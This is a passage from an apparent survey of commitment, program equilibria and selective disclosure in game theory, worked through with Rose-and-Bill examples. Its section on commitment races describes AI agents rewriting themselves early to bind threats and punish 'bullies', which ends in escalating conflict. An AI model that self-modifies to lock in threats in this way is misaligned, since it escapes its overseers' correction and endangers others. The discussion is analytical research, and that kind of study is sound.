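The cooperation results therefore show payoff maximisers choosing programs in a larger game, where submitting a program that cooperates can give the highest payoff, rather than cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma itself.

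Schelling built a larger game of this kind, though without programs. He started with a two-by-two game in which one player picks a column and the other then picks a row, and he let the row player make a binding commitment to a row before play. Listing every complete plan for each player gives a table of 12 rows and 8 columns. The row player gets 2 without a commitment and 5 with the right one. Schelling found the exercise instructive, but warned that the big table leaves out the timing and communication that make commitments work. The table of shown and hidden programs leaves them out too, so it can't represent Rose showing her program first.

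Now suppose an agent plays for itself rather than for a separate user, and its procedure is payoff maximisation. If it reveals that procedure, it reveals that it will defect. To gain from disclosure, it has to change something first.

A payoff maximiser could hand the decision to someone or something else, which would separate it from the decision-maker as a user is separate from a program. One of Schelling's house buyers acts for a board of directors that has authorised him to pay no more than $16,000 and can't meet again for months. The maximiser could also rewrite its own procedure to follow a conditional rule, but then it would no longer be a payoff maximiser when the time came to act. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be rational to become such an agent.

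A payoff maximiser could also keep its procedure and change its payoffs. Schelling describes a commitment as a visible and irreversible reduction of some of one's own payoffs. Suppose Bill acts first and Rose has left a deposit worth 1.5 with a third party, which she loses if she keeps her cap after Bill gives his. Keeping her cap would then earn her 1.5 and giving it would earn her 2, so as a payoff maximiser she would give it. If she shows Bill her unaltered procedure and the terms of the deposit, his best move is to give his cap. If they act simultaneously, both need to make a deposit. Giving is then the best reply to giving (2 against 1.5), but keeping is still the best reply to keeping (0 against −1), so they may or may not cooperate.

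Schelling points out that such penalties are weaker than they look, because the third party can agree to waive them. Once Bill has given his cap, Rose could offer the holder of her deposit 0.5 to waive the penalty. She would end up with 2.5 and the holder with 0.5, so both would be better off than if she kept her word. The deposit binds her only if she can't reach the holder in time, or if the holder values a reputation for never renegotiating.

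Critch and colleagues think players can often change themselves in the way disclosure requires. They argue that a Nash equilibrium already presupposes some transparency, because the players must somehow have come to understand what each of them will do. Players who can reach that understanding could reveal commitments through the same channel. Institutions or self-repairing software could make the necessary changes to themselves.

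The argument is weaker for the Prisoner's Dilemma than for other games. Defection is dominant there, so the players can reach mutual defection without understanding each other. Bill also needs stronger evidence that Rose is telling the truth when she reveals a commitment than when she announces an ordinary equilibrium. Rose gains nothing by deviating from a Nash equilibrium she has announced if she expects Bill to play his part. But if she says that she will run CliqueBot, and Bill responds with CliqueBot, she could gain 1 by running DefectBot instead.

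### What the folk theorem leaves open

Even if Rose and Bill both want to disclose, they have to choose what to disclose. Kalai and colleagues' folk theorem shows how much choice they have. In their construction, each player's device contains a target lottery over the game's outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the two target lotteries match, the devices add the two numbers, keep the fractional part of the sum, and use it to draw an outcome from the lottery. Neither player can rig the draw as long as the other picks a number at random. If the targets differ, or if either player has stayed out, both players make their fallback moves.

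Without disclosure, Rose gets 0 in the cap game. The theorem shows only that she gets between 0 and 2⅔ in a disclosure equilibrium.

She could also get 0 because she and Bill disclose programs with different targets. Suppose that each chooses between two programs. The even program aims at 2 each. The tilted program has Bill cooperating only half the time, so it aims at 0.5 for Rose and 2.5 for Bill. Each program defects unless the other has the same text:

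| | Bill shows even | Bill shows tilted |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose shows even** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Rose shows tilted** | 0, 0 | 0.5, 2.5 |

Both matching pairs are equilibria. Rose prefers the even one and Bill prefers the tilted one. There is also an equilibrium in which they choose at random, with Rose showing the even program five times in nine and Bill showing it one time in five. Both players disclose every time, but their programs fail to match in 8 cases out of 15, which leaves both with nothing. Bill averages about 1.1 and Rose averages 0.4, which is less than she would get by accepting the tilted deal.

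Talking beforehand would help if they only needed to agree on the exact text, but they also disagree about who should get more. If Rose can show her program first, that settles the disagreement in her favour. Bill would like to go first for the same reason.

A third party could also limit which devices the players can choose. Kalai and colleagues suggest designing sets of devices that produce only efficient outcomes, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, or only fair ones. Xiong (2018) claims in a preliminary draft, *Commitment Design*, that a suitable commitment protocol can always achieve efficiency. In the cap game, an efficient outcome could still give one player 2⅔ and the other nothing.

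A designer also can't remove the secrecy equilibrium if the players choose simultaneously and are free to stay out. If Bill stays out and keeps his cap, no device Rose picks can change what he does, so she can't get more than 0 by committing. The same is true for Bill if Rose stays out. To remove that equilibrium, the designer would have to let one player show a program first or make disclosure compulsory.

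## When revealing the procedure costs the agent

In the cap game, Rose loses nothing by telling Bill that she is a payoff maximiser. In other games, telling him this can lower her payoff considerably, and so can showing him any program whose move he can predict.

### Matching pennies

Rose and Bill each lay down a coin. If the coins match, Rose wins 1 from Bill, and if they differ, Bill wins 1 from Rose. One player's gain is always the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum.

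Suppose Bill hides his program and Rose shows hers. If hers always plays heads, he plays tails and she loses 1. She could make it more elaborate, say by having it play heads on prime-numbered dates, but Bill can run it himself and play the opposite. Any deterministic program, meaning one that always gives the same output for the same input, loses 1 once he has read it.

If Rose's program instead tosses a fair coin at the moment of play, Bill can read every line and still learn only that heads and tails are equally likely. Each of his moves wins half the time, so Rose loses nothing on average. If the coin is biased and the program plays heads with probability p, Bill plays the opposite of its more likely move and Rose averages −|2p − 1|, which is −0.2 when p is 0.6.

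Many programs get their coin tosses from a pseudo-random generator, a formula that turns a starting number (the seed) into a sequence that looks random. If the text Rose shows includes the generator and the seed, Bill can compute the toss in advance and she loses 1 again. Leaving out the seed helps only if he can't work it out. Suppose the seed is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. Leaving it out is safe enough for a single round, since about half of the seeds give heads. But if they play repeatedly, each of her moves rules out about half of the remaining seeds, so after about ten rounds he knows her seed and wins every round from then on.

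Rose can therefore publish her rule, as long as she keeps the draw, and anything Bill could compute it from, secret until he has moved.

Letting the programs read each other wouldn't improve on this. Each player's minimax value is 0 and their payoffs always add up to 0, so by Tennenholtz's folk theorem every program equilibrium gives each player 0.

### Being found out

Von Neumann and Morgenstern approached zero-sum games in much this way in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). They compared the original game with two altered ones. In the minorant game, Rose moves first and Bill sees her move before choosing his. In the majorant game, Bill moves first and Rose sees his. Wärneryd names these two games as the inspiration for Nigel Howard's metagames. If u(a, b) is Rose's payoff when she plays a and Bill plays b, the two games are worth this much to her:

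minorant: max over a of min over b of u(a, b)

majorant: min over b of max over a of u(a, b)

In matching pennies the first value is −1 and the second is 1, so the outcome depends on which player learns the other's move. In chess the two values are the same in theory, so the owner of a perfect chess program could publish it without doing any worse. Actual chess programs make mistakes, though, and an opponent with the code could search for them.

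If the players choose probabilities instead of moves, the second player sees the first player's probabilities but not the move drawn from them. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite two-player zero-sum game, a player can then guarantee the same expected payoff whether it goes first or second. In matching pennies, that payoff is 0. A payoff maximiser that can compute the best probabilities therefore loses nothing by revealing them in these games.

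Von Neumann and Morgenstern recommended random play because a player who doesn't know her own next move can't give it away. But if Bill tosses a fair coin, Rose averages 0 whatever she does, so she seems to have no reason to toss one too. Reny and Robson, in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, give her a reason by letting each player think that the opponent may have found out the probabilities that player is using. Suppose Rose puts the chance of this at 0.1. If she always plays heads, she averages −0.1, because in one case out of ten Bill knows and plays tails. If she tosses a fair coin, she averages 0. Reny and Robson show that a model of this kind approximates the equilibria of almost any two-player game, zero-sum or not.

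Choosing by a fair coin also wins nothing on average, even against a predictable player. In Edgar Allan Poe's story *The Purloined Letter*, a schoolboy wins all the marbles in his school at a guessing game like this one by judging how clever each opponent is and working out what someone that clever would do. The economist Sakai uses the story to question von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach. Suppose Bill plays heads 60% of the time without realising it. Rose could win 0.2 per round by always playing heads, but only while he doesn't know she is doing this. If she has to publish her program, she loses this sort of profit.

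### Chicken

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, they get 3 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, they crash and get 0:

| | Bill swerves | Bill goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Rose goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Neither move dominates. Rose wants to go straight if Bill swerves and to swerve if Bill goes straight. If neither can observe anything about the other, there is an equilibrium in which each swerves half the time. If Bill does this, Rose's expected payoff is 2 whether she swerves (the average of 3 and 1) or goes straight (the average of 4 and 0). The same holds for Bill, and they crash one time in four.

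Now suppose Rose is a best responder, who reads the program Bill has committed to and makes the reply that earns her the most. She lets Bill see this, so he shows her a program that always goes straight. She swerves, because that earns her 1 instead of 0, and Bill gets 4. By revealing how she decides, Rose has cut her own payoff from 2 to 1 and raised Bill's from 2 to 4.

Bill needs both pieces of information about Rose. If her program can't read his, it can't react to his commitment, and Bill gains nothing by showing her his program. So Rose can protect herself by refusing to look at it, although in the cap game that refusal would have ruined her chances of cooperation.

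If Rose reads Bill's program, keeping quiet about how she responds to it helps her less than one might expect. Suppose Bill thinks she is a best responder with probability r and otherwise goes straight regardless. If he commits to going straight, his expected payoff is 4r. If he commits to swerving, she goes straight either way and he gets 1. Going straight is therefore better for him whenever r is above ¼. Secrecy deters him only if he thinks she is at least three times as likely to go straight regardless as to best-respond. If he assumes by default that other people are payoff maximisers, as game theorists usually do, her silence won't deter him.

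She would do better to adopt a different procedure and reveal that one. If she is the first to show a program that always goes straight, a best-responding Bill swerves and she gets 4. She could also use a counterpart of CliqueBot that swerves if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise goes straight. Two users who both show it get 3 each, and neither can get more than 1 by switching. But if Bill has already committed to going straight, Rose crashes with this program and gets 0, whereas a best responder would get 1.

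Businesses that compete on quantity face the same problem. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) traces the study of commitment back to the economist von Stackelberg, who argued that a firm gains if it can commit to how much it will produce. Suppose Rose and Bill can each produce any amount at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If Bill commits first, knowing that Rose will make the best reply, he produces 6. Her best reply is 3, so the price is 3, and he earns 18 while she earns 9. Game theorists call the player who commits the Stackelberg leader and the other one the follower. Because Bill can predict her reply, Rose earns 7 less as the follower than she would if they chose at the same time.

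### Threats and demands

A best responder is also an easy target for threats. Suppose Bill can demand 2 from Rose and threaten damage that would lower her payoff by 5 and his by 1. If he knows that she is a payoff maximiser and he can bind himself to carry out the threat, he makes it. She gives in, because losing 2 is better than losing 5.

If she hides her procedure, Bill has to guess the probability r that she will pay. He gains 2 from a threat if she pays and loses 1 if she doesn't, so he expects 2r − (1 − r) = 3r − 1. He doesn't threaten her if r is below ⅓. She can also deter him by showing him, before he binds himself, a program that never pays. He would then be certain to lose 1 by threatening her, so he doesn't, and she loses nothing. If he has already bound himself when she shows it, she loses 5 and he loses 1.

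Disclosure can hurt Bill in this game too. Once Rose has refused, carrying out the threat would only lower his payoff by 1. If he can't bind himself and she can see that he is a payoff maximiser, she knows he won't carry it out, so she refuses.

Bargaining works much like Chicken. Suppose Rose and Bill divide ten units by each naming a whole number. If the numbers add up to ten or less, each gets what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. If neither can see the other's number, asking for five each is an equilibrium and the obvious one to aim at. But if Bill knows from Rose's program that she will read his number and ask for whatever is left, he asks for nine and she gets one. This happens even if her program contains no private information about how much she values the units, though leaking that could hurt her too.

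### The race to commit

Rose's defences against exploitation mostly require her to commit before Bill does, and he has the same reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this can end in disaster. He considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats themselves. Whichever of them commits first can largely control what the other does.

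The race can be worked out for Chicken. Suppose Rose and Bill can each bind themselves to going straight before finding out whether the other has. If only one does so, the other sees it and swerves. If neither does, they play the ordinary game and expect 2 each:

| | Bill waits | Bill commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose waits** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Rose commits** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is another game of Chicken, with less to gain from mutual restraint. In the equilibrium where both agents choose at random, each commits two times in three and has an expected payoff of only 1⅓. Both commit and crash four times in nine. They would be better off if neither could commit, or if neither could see the other's commitments.

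For Kokotajlo, the order that matters is the order in which agents learn about each other and commit, rather than the order in clock time. Agents learn about each other while making their own choices, and each yields to the commitments it has learned about so far, so an agent has a reason to settle its policy before thinking much about the others. This pressure is strongest when others can observe the agent's reasoning and act on it, because the agent can't bluff.

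In his example of a disaster, two artificial agents each think a little about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies, but they define bullying slightly differently. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. When they meet years later, they are locked into war.

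Suppose Rose and Bill have ten units to divide, and Bill has no use for more than five. The Nash solution gives them five each, because that division maximises the product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them two thirds of the most they could gain, which is ten for Rose and five for Bill, so she gets 6⅔ and he gets 3⅓. If Rose has bound herself to Kalai–Smorodinsky and Bill has bound himself to Nash, their claims add up to 11⅔. Both claims are reasonable, but if each punishes the other for exceeding a fair share, they lose far more than the 1⅔ units in dispute.

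Kokotajlo answers several objections. One is that agents clever enough to be dangerous would foresee the disaster. He replies that they have a motive to commit early, when they know less, so they may not be very clever when they do. Another is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He thinks lasting commitments would be much easier for an agent that can alter its code, and that such an agent might care less about its reputation. A third is that any agent hasty enough to fall for this argument would also fall for many other silly ones and be harmless. He hopes so, but wouldn't count on it. He describes his claims as strong but weakly held.

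A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed a simple defence in which an agent makes its own commitment before simulating the other agent, so that it can't give way to what the simulation would have shown. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and kept only the weaker claim that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating. The original defence has another weakness in Chicken, because two drivers who commit before looking may both commit to going straight.

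Limiting the damage from small overlaps would still be useful. Suppose Bill proposes to take five units when Rose thinks he is entitled to 3⅓. Instead of always refusing, her program could accept slightly less than two times in three. He would then expect slightly less than 3⅓, so he would gain nothing by asking for too much, and she would still get her five units most of the time. A waiting period before commitments take effect could also help, because each side could see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. But that could start a new race to be the last to withdraw, so the rules would need some care.

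### Committing to the odds

Although the follower can lose, the leader usually gains. In the model used by von Stengel and Zamir (2010) in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, one player commits to a strategy, which may assign probabilities to several actions. The other player sees the commitment and always makes a best reply. In a finite two-player game, the leader's possible payoffs are, taken as a set, at least as high as the same player's equilibrium payoffs when both choose at once. An earlier report, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), adds that in games without special ties the leader has exactly one such payoff, so the leader does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

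A guard's patrols are a good example. Suppose Rose owns a warehouse that Bill might break into at night. A patrol costs her 1. A break-in earns Bill 1 and costs her 10 if nobody is on patrol. If she is on patrol, it costs him 4 and costs her 6, including the patrol:

| | Bill stays away | Bill breaks in |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose patrols** | −1, 0 | −6, −4 |
| **Rose stays at home** | 0, 0 | −10, 1 |

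If they choose at the same time, then in the only equilibrium Rose patrols on one night in five, Bill breaks in on one night in five, and Rose averages −2. She can't improve on this by patrolling more often, because Bill doesn't know her rule and so doesn't respond to it.

Now suppose Rose publishes the rule that she patrols each night with probability ¼, but keeps the draw secret. On any night, Bill expects ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 4 = −0.25 from breaking in, so he stays away. Rose's only loss is from patrolling, so she averages −0.25. If she also published the list of patrol nights, Bill would break in every night she stayed home, and her average would fall to −7.75. She therefore does better by revealing the probability and keeping the list secret. *Leadership in singleton congestion games* mentions security as a field where such commitments have had many successful real-world applications.

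The rule has to bind Rose, because as long as Bill stays away, she would save 1 on any night she skipped the patrol. If he worked out that she was doing this, he would come back. Bill also has to be able to learn the odds of a patrol, and he would learn very little about them from seeing an empty car park on one night.

*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows how much of the benefit depends on randomising. If the leader's best commitment is to a single move, that move and the follower's best reply already form a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, unless the game has special ties. For example, Rose's commitment to going straight in Chicken selects the equilibrium she likes best from those that already existed. The patrol rule keeps Bill away altogether, which no equilibrium of the simultaneous game does.

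Von Stengel and Zamir's result requires the follower always to make a best reply, so it doesn't cover a Bill who breaks in out of spite. If Rose patrols exactly one night in five, Bill is indifferent between breaking in and staying away. She averages −0.2 if he stays away and −9.2 if he breaks in every night, so she should patrol slightly more often. Von Stengel and Zamir also find that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players. The leader also needs to be able to commit precisely. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* studies a leader who can only commit to choosing from certain sets of actions. If these sets divide her options into separate intervals, her payoff is between the simultaneous payoff and the full leader's payoff, but with other collections of sets it can fall below her worst payoff in the simultaneous game.

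Their theorem also doesn't guarantee anything to the player who goes second. A payoff maximiser that reveals only its best-response rule makes itself the follower, which is the worse position in Chicken and the quantity game.

### Plans that leak or are for sale

An agent may not control who learns its plan. Matsui (1989), in *Information Leakage Forces Cooperation*, studied two players who meet repeatedly, with some probability that one spies on the other's strategy. He concluded that such leaks force the players to cooperate, and the cap game shows why a leak might have this effect.

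Suppose Rose and Bill play the cap game repeatedly, and both plan to defect every time. Rose could instead plan to defect until Bill gives his cap, then cooperate as long as he does. If Bill never learns of this plan, he keeps defecting and she gets 0 per round, as before. If it leaks while he can still revise his own plan, he gives his cap in the first round, losing 1, and then gets 2 in every later round. Rose gets 3 in the first round and 2 after that. If Bill starts out planning to defect, Rose's new plan does no worse than her old one, and it does better if it leaks, however unlikely that is. In Matsui's setting, a player therefore has reason to write a plan that would do well if the opponent happened to read it.

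In Solan and Yariv's *Games with espionage* (2004), both players fix their strategies before play, and player 1 can buy information about how player 2 has decided to respond. The information is noisy, so it may be wrong. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, contrast this with their own model, where the information is free and either player may have it.

One of Solan and Yariv's examples is the chain-store game, in which Bill decides whether to enter a market where Rose has an established shop. If Bill stays out, she gets 3 and he gets 0. If he enters and she shares the market, they get 1 each. If he enters and she starts a price war, she gets 0 and he gets −1. Without spying, Bill enters because he expects Rose to share, which gives her 1 instead of 0. If she could show him a binding plan to fight, he would stay out and she would get 3.

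Solan and Yariv find that espionage occurs in such games exactly when these two payoffs differ, here 1 and 3. In a 1998 working paper, they report that if spying is cheap enough, some of the established shops plan to fight and the rest plan to share. In a simplified version, suppose Bill can pay 0.1 to learn Rose's plan for certain. In one equilibrium, he spies one time in three and otherwise enters without looking, while she plans to fight one time in ten. When she plans to fight, she gets 3 if he has spied and 0 if he hasn't, which averages to 1, the same as she gets by sharing. Bill averages 0.8, less than the 1 he would get if spying were impossible, because the chance that he will spy leads Rose to plan to fight some of the time.

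It hasn't helped her either, since an occasional leak is a poor substitute for showing the plan openly.

Solan and Yariv also report two findings about games with two moves per player. First, the price of the information determines whether the spy buys it but, unless the game is degenerate, doesn't affect which information the spy buys. Second, the spy acts on the report as if it were certain, even though it may be wrong. This makes sense because a spy who was going to ignore the report wouldn't pay for it.

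Where the two sides' interests conflict more sharply, the target has reason to confuse the spy. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe a target that hedges its messages when it suspects someone is listening. If the spy does not act on what it hears, the target grows less suspicious and more truthful, so the spy is more tempted to act on the next message and reveal itself.

### Disclosure by type of game

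The table shows Rose's payoff when Bill learns something about her procedure before he chooses, and compares it with her payoff when neither player can see anything about the other. When she reveals a plan or rule, she must follow it.

| Game | What Bill learns about Rose | Her payoff | If neither sees anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | She plays a fixed move, or uses a generator with a known seed | −1 | 0 |
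| Matching pennies | She tosses a fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| Chicken | She makes the best reply to his commitment | 1 | 2 |
| Chicken | She always goes straight | 4 | 2 |
| Quantity competition | She makes the best reply to his output | 9 | 16 |
| Dividing ten units | She takes whatever he leaves | 1 | 5 |
| Threat | She pays if he is bound to carry it out | −2 | −2, or 0 if he doubts that she would pay |
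| Threat | She never pays (shown before he is bound) | 0 | −2, or 0 if he doubts that she would pay |
| Warehouse | She patrols with probability ¼ | −0.25 | −2 |
| Warehouse | She patrols with probability ¼, and on which nights | −7.75 | −2 |
| Chain store | She will fight if he enters | 3 | 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | She is a payoff maximiser | 0 | 0 |

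## Revealing only part of the procedure

If Rose shows Bill her whole program, he may learn more than how it responds to his. Suppose she is selling a boat and her program accepts any offer of $4,000 or more. Bill will then offer $4,000. A program that runs a warehouse might reveal which door has no alarm. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) point out in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that an agent that shares its source code may give away its private information this way and get none in return.

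Rose would therefore like to black out some lines. But Bill may draw conclusions from a blacked-out line, and he may need to see it before he can safely cooperate.

### What silence gives away

DiGiovanni and Clifton trace the standard argument about silence to two papers from 1981, by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Economists call it unravelling.

Suppose the boat is worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 or $5,000 to Bill, and he thinks these values equally likely. Rose knows the value from a surveyor's report, which she can choose to show him. Bill pays whatever he expects the boat to be worth. If sellers never showed their reports, he would pay $3,000, so the owner of a $4,000 or $5,000 boat would do better by showing hers. Bill can work this out, so he takes a silent seller's boat to be worth $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000, and pays $2,000. Now the owner of a $3,000 boat does better by showing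 her report. That brings the price for silent sellers down to $1,500, so the owner of a $2,000 boat shows hers too. Only the owner of the worst boat then has nothing to gain by showing her report, and Bill pays a silent seller $1,000.

Rose doesn't have to show Bill the report, but if she keeps it private, he will assume the worst. If the same held for programs, Bill would assume that every line Rose blacked out contained whatever he would like least, so she might as well show him everything.

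### Where the argument fails for code

The argument assumes that Rose can't show a false report. When she shows code, that assumption holds only if she can prove that the code is the program that will run, which is a large problem of its own.

Bill also has to know that Rose has a report. Suppose there is an even chance that she never had the boat surveyed. If the owners of $1,000 and $2,000 boats keep quiet, Bill values a silent seller's boat at about $2,570, because she may have no report. Both owners therefore gain by keeping quiet, and the unravelling stops there. An agent may likewise have no readable version of its own procedure, so its silence needn't mean it has something to hide.

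Showing the report must also be cheap. If it costs $600, the owner of a $2,000 boat clears $1,400 by showing it. If she and the owner of the $1,000 boat both stay silent, Bill pays $1,500, so she can do better by saying nothing. The main drawback of revealing code is often that the other side can copy it. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier and longer version of their paper, cite an example by Okuno-Fujiwara and colleagues in which a firm stays silent to protect a secret technology and so also hides other information that would have helped everyone.

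Finally, the better types of seller must gain when Bill learns the truth. (A player's type is whatever she privately knows about herself.) This condition fails when the seller's private information is her reservation price, the lowest price she would accept. Suppose Bill knows that the boat is worth $6,500 to him, but Rose's reservation price is equally likely to be $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 or $5,000. He makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. His best offer is $3,000, which she accepts three times in five. She gains $2,000 if her reservation price is $1,000, and $1,000 if it is $2,000. If she proves her reservation price, he offers exactly that and she gains nothing. No seller gains by proving hers, so they can all stay silent.

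*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) covers games like this, in which a player who reveals her type gets no more than she would by walking away. Its main result is that disclosure can lead to virtually the same payoffs as an information flow designed in advance. The boat sale shows how partial disclosure can help. Suppose sellers with a reservation price of $4,000 or $5,000 prove only that their price is at least $4,000. Bill then does best to offer $5,000, because that earns him $1,500 for certain, while $4,000 would earn him $2,500 half the time. He still offers the silent sellers $3,000. Every boat now sells. The $4,000 seller gains $1,000 instead of nothing, and Bill's average gain rises from $2,100 to $2,700.

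Another equilibrium is worse for sellers. If Bill assumes that a silent seller would accept $1,000, and that a seller who proves only a range would accept the lowest price in it, he never offers more than he has to. Sellers then have no reason to hide their exact prices, and none of them gains anything. Rose would have been better off with no means of proof, and *From Design to Disclosure* warns that this can happen.

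The better equilibrium requires Rose to prove that the figure is at least $4,000 without revealing exactly what it is. She can't do that by showing Bill the line of code that contains it.

### Strength and weakness in the same file

DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate the problem with an example about war, adapted from Slantchev and Tarar. Two countries, Rose and Bill, dispute territory worth 1. Bill offers Rose a share, and if she refuses, they fight. The winner takes all the territory, and the war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Rose wins with probability 0.7 if her army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and Bill thinks there is a 30% chance that it is strong.

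A strong Rose expects 0.6 from fighting and a weak Rose expects 0.2. Bill could offer 0.6, which either type of Rose would accept, and keep 0.4. If he offers 0.2 instead, he keeps 0.8 when she is weak and expects 0.2 from war when she is strong, an average of 0.62. So he offers 0.2, and a strong Rose goes to war.

A strong Rose could avoid the war by letting in inspectors to count her troops. Bill would then offer her 0.6, so she would lose nothing. But the inspectors would also find her weak point, which is in one of two places. If Bill makes a sneak attack on the right place, he gains 0.1 and Rose loses 0.3, but if he attacks the wrong one, he loses 0.2. He will therefore attack only if he knows which place is right. Since the inspection would tell him, it would leave Rose with 0.3, so she keeps the inspectors out and fights.

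She would not have this problem if she could prove her strength without revealing anything else. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that advanced AI systems may face similar problems. If a neural network has no cleanly separated parts, an agent that shares all of it risks exposing something an opponent could exploit.

They also cite a result by Hagenbach and colleagues that helps explain why the boat example differs from the war example. If we draw an arrow from each type to every type it would like to pass for, and the arrows never form a loop, then full unravelling is guaranteed, provided players can prove their types. In the boat example, every owner would like to pass for the owner of a better boat, and none for the owner of a worse one, so there is no loop. In the war example, Rose would like Bill to think her weak point is in the south if it is in the north, and in the north if it is in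 the south, so the arrows form a loop.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is to let each player's commitment device decide what to disclose as well as how to act. The game runs in this order:

1. Each player learns their own type.
2. Each player submits a device, without seeing the others' devices. It contains a disclosure rule and an action rule.
3. A public lottery produces a random signal, which the devices can use to coordinate.
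4. Each disclosure rule looks at the other players' devices and decides, separately for each player, whether to prove its own player's type to them or tell them nothing.
5. Each action rule picks an action, based on the devices, the signal and whatever types the others have proved.

Suppose Rose and Bill both want a peaceful settlement that gives her 0.7 if she is strong and 0.2 if she is weak. Rose's device lets the inspectors in only if Bill's device is the one that makes these offers without launching a sneak attack on her weak point. Bill's device makes the offers only if hers is the one that lets the inspectors in. A strong Rose now gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, a weak Rose gets 0.2 as before, and Bill averages 0.65 instead of 0.62.

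If Bill submits some other device, he learns nothing under Rose's disclosure rule, and she refuses his offer under her action rule. He has to fight without knowing her strength or weak point, and he averages 0.48. The order matters because if her device let the inspectors in before punishing him, he would know where to attack. According to DiGiovanni and Clifton, the devices that Peters and Szentes studied in 2012 disclose unconditionally, which leaves the punishing player open to this kind of exploitation, so they can support fewer outcomes.

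With three or more players, the players who keep to the agreement prove their types to each other but not to the player who deviates. They can then coordinate a punishment that depends on their types, while the deviator has to respond without knowing those types.

The general result is another folk theorem. The equilibrium payoffs of this game are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational. "Interim" refers to the stage at which each player knows only their own type. Let x(t) be what player j expects from the agreement when j's type is t. The payoffs are interim individually rational if the other players have a punishment σ such that, for every type t,

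x(t) ≥ max over a of E[u(a, σ) | t],

where u is j's payoff, a is j's action, and the average is over what j doesn't know about the others. One punishment has to work against every type of j, since a deviator may not have proved their own. The proof follows the lines of Tennenholtz's. A deviator gets at most the right-hand side, so deviating doesn't pay, and a player whom an agreement promised less than that would leave it.

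Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for players who can commit but can't prove their types. In that setting the payoffs also have to be incentive compatible, meaning that no type would gain by claiming to be another. The peaceful settlement doesn't meet this condition, because a weak Rose would claim to be strong and get 0.7 instead of 0.2. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop the condition because Bill's device responds to the type Rose proves rather than the one she claims. A weak Rose can't prove that she is strong, and if she submits a device that proves nothing, she gets a war worth 0.2 to her.

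### Bargaining over a sale

In 1983 Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that if a buyer and seller each know only what the goods are worth to themselves, and the possible values overlap, no voluntary bargaining scheme without an outside subsidy can guarantee that they trade whenever both could gain.

A small example shows where the money runs out. Suppose the boat is worth $2,000 or $6,000 to Bill, and Rose's reservation price is $1,000 or $5,000, with all four combinations equally likely. They should trade unless her reservation price is $5,000 and the boat is worth only $2,000 to him. Suppose also that a scheme sets the payments based on what each of them reports.

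If Rose needs $5,000, she sells half the time, so she must receive at least $2,500 on average. If she needs only $1,000, she could pretend to need $5,000, receive the same $2,500 on average, and give up the boat only half the time, leaving her $2,000 ahead. When she is honest she always gives up the boat, so she must receive at least $3,000 to do as well. Averaged over both cases, Rose must receive at least $2,750.

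If the boat is worth $2,000 to Bill, he buys it half the time and so pays at most $1,000 on average. If it is worth $6,000 to him, he could pretend it is worth $2,000 and come out $2,000 ahead, so he won't pay more than $4,000 when he is honest. Averaged over the two cases, he pays at most $2,500, which is $250 less than Rose needs.

Conditional disclosure removes the need to reward honesty. Suppose each device proves its player's figure to the other, trades at the price halfway between the two figures if there is a gain to share, and refuses to trade with any device that works differently. Rose then expects to gain $1,500 if she needs $1,000, and $250 if she needs $5,000. Bill likewise expects to gain $1,500 if he has his higher value, and $250 if he has his lower one. Either player would get nothing by submitting a different device, so they trade whenever there is a gain to share.

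This solution relies on Rose being able to prove her reservation price, and her code may not do that. The code shows what price the program will accept, but a user who would take $1,000 can still write $5,000 into it. Code is good evidence of the private information of the agent running it, such as how much an autonomous agent values the boat, but much weaker evidence of the private information of a user the agent acts for.

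Conditional disclosure can also help when players are free to prove any part of their private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton's earlier version describes an auction in which two firms bid for a prize and both pay their bids. Each firm privately values the prize at some amount s between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm reveals its valuation, and each bids s²/2 and expects to gain s²/2. If they could disclose conditionally, the firm with the lower valuation could bid nothing and the other could win with a tiny bid. A firm that values the prize at 0.8 would then expect to gain almost 0.64 instead of 0.32. Without proof, this agreement would collapse because the firm with the lower valuation would claim to have the higher one.

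### Who discloses first

If each player will disclose only if the other does, both can be left waiting. The devices in the folk theorem avoid this in the same way as CliqueBot, though they are also as brittle. Each device's decision depends on which device the other player submitted, not on that device's decision, so neither has to wait for the other.

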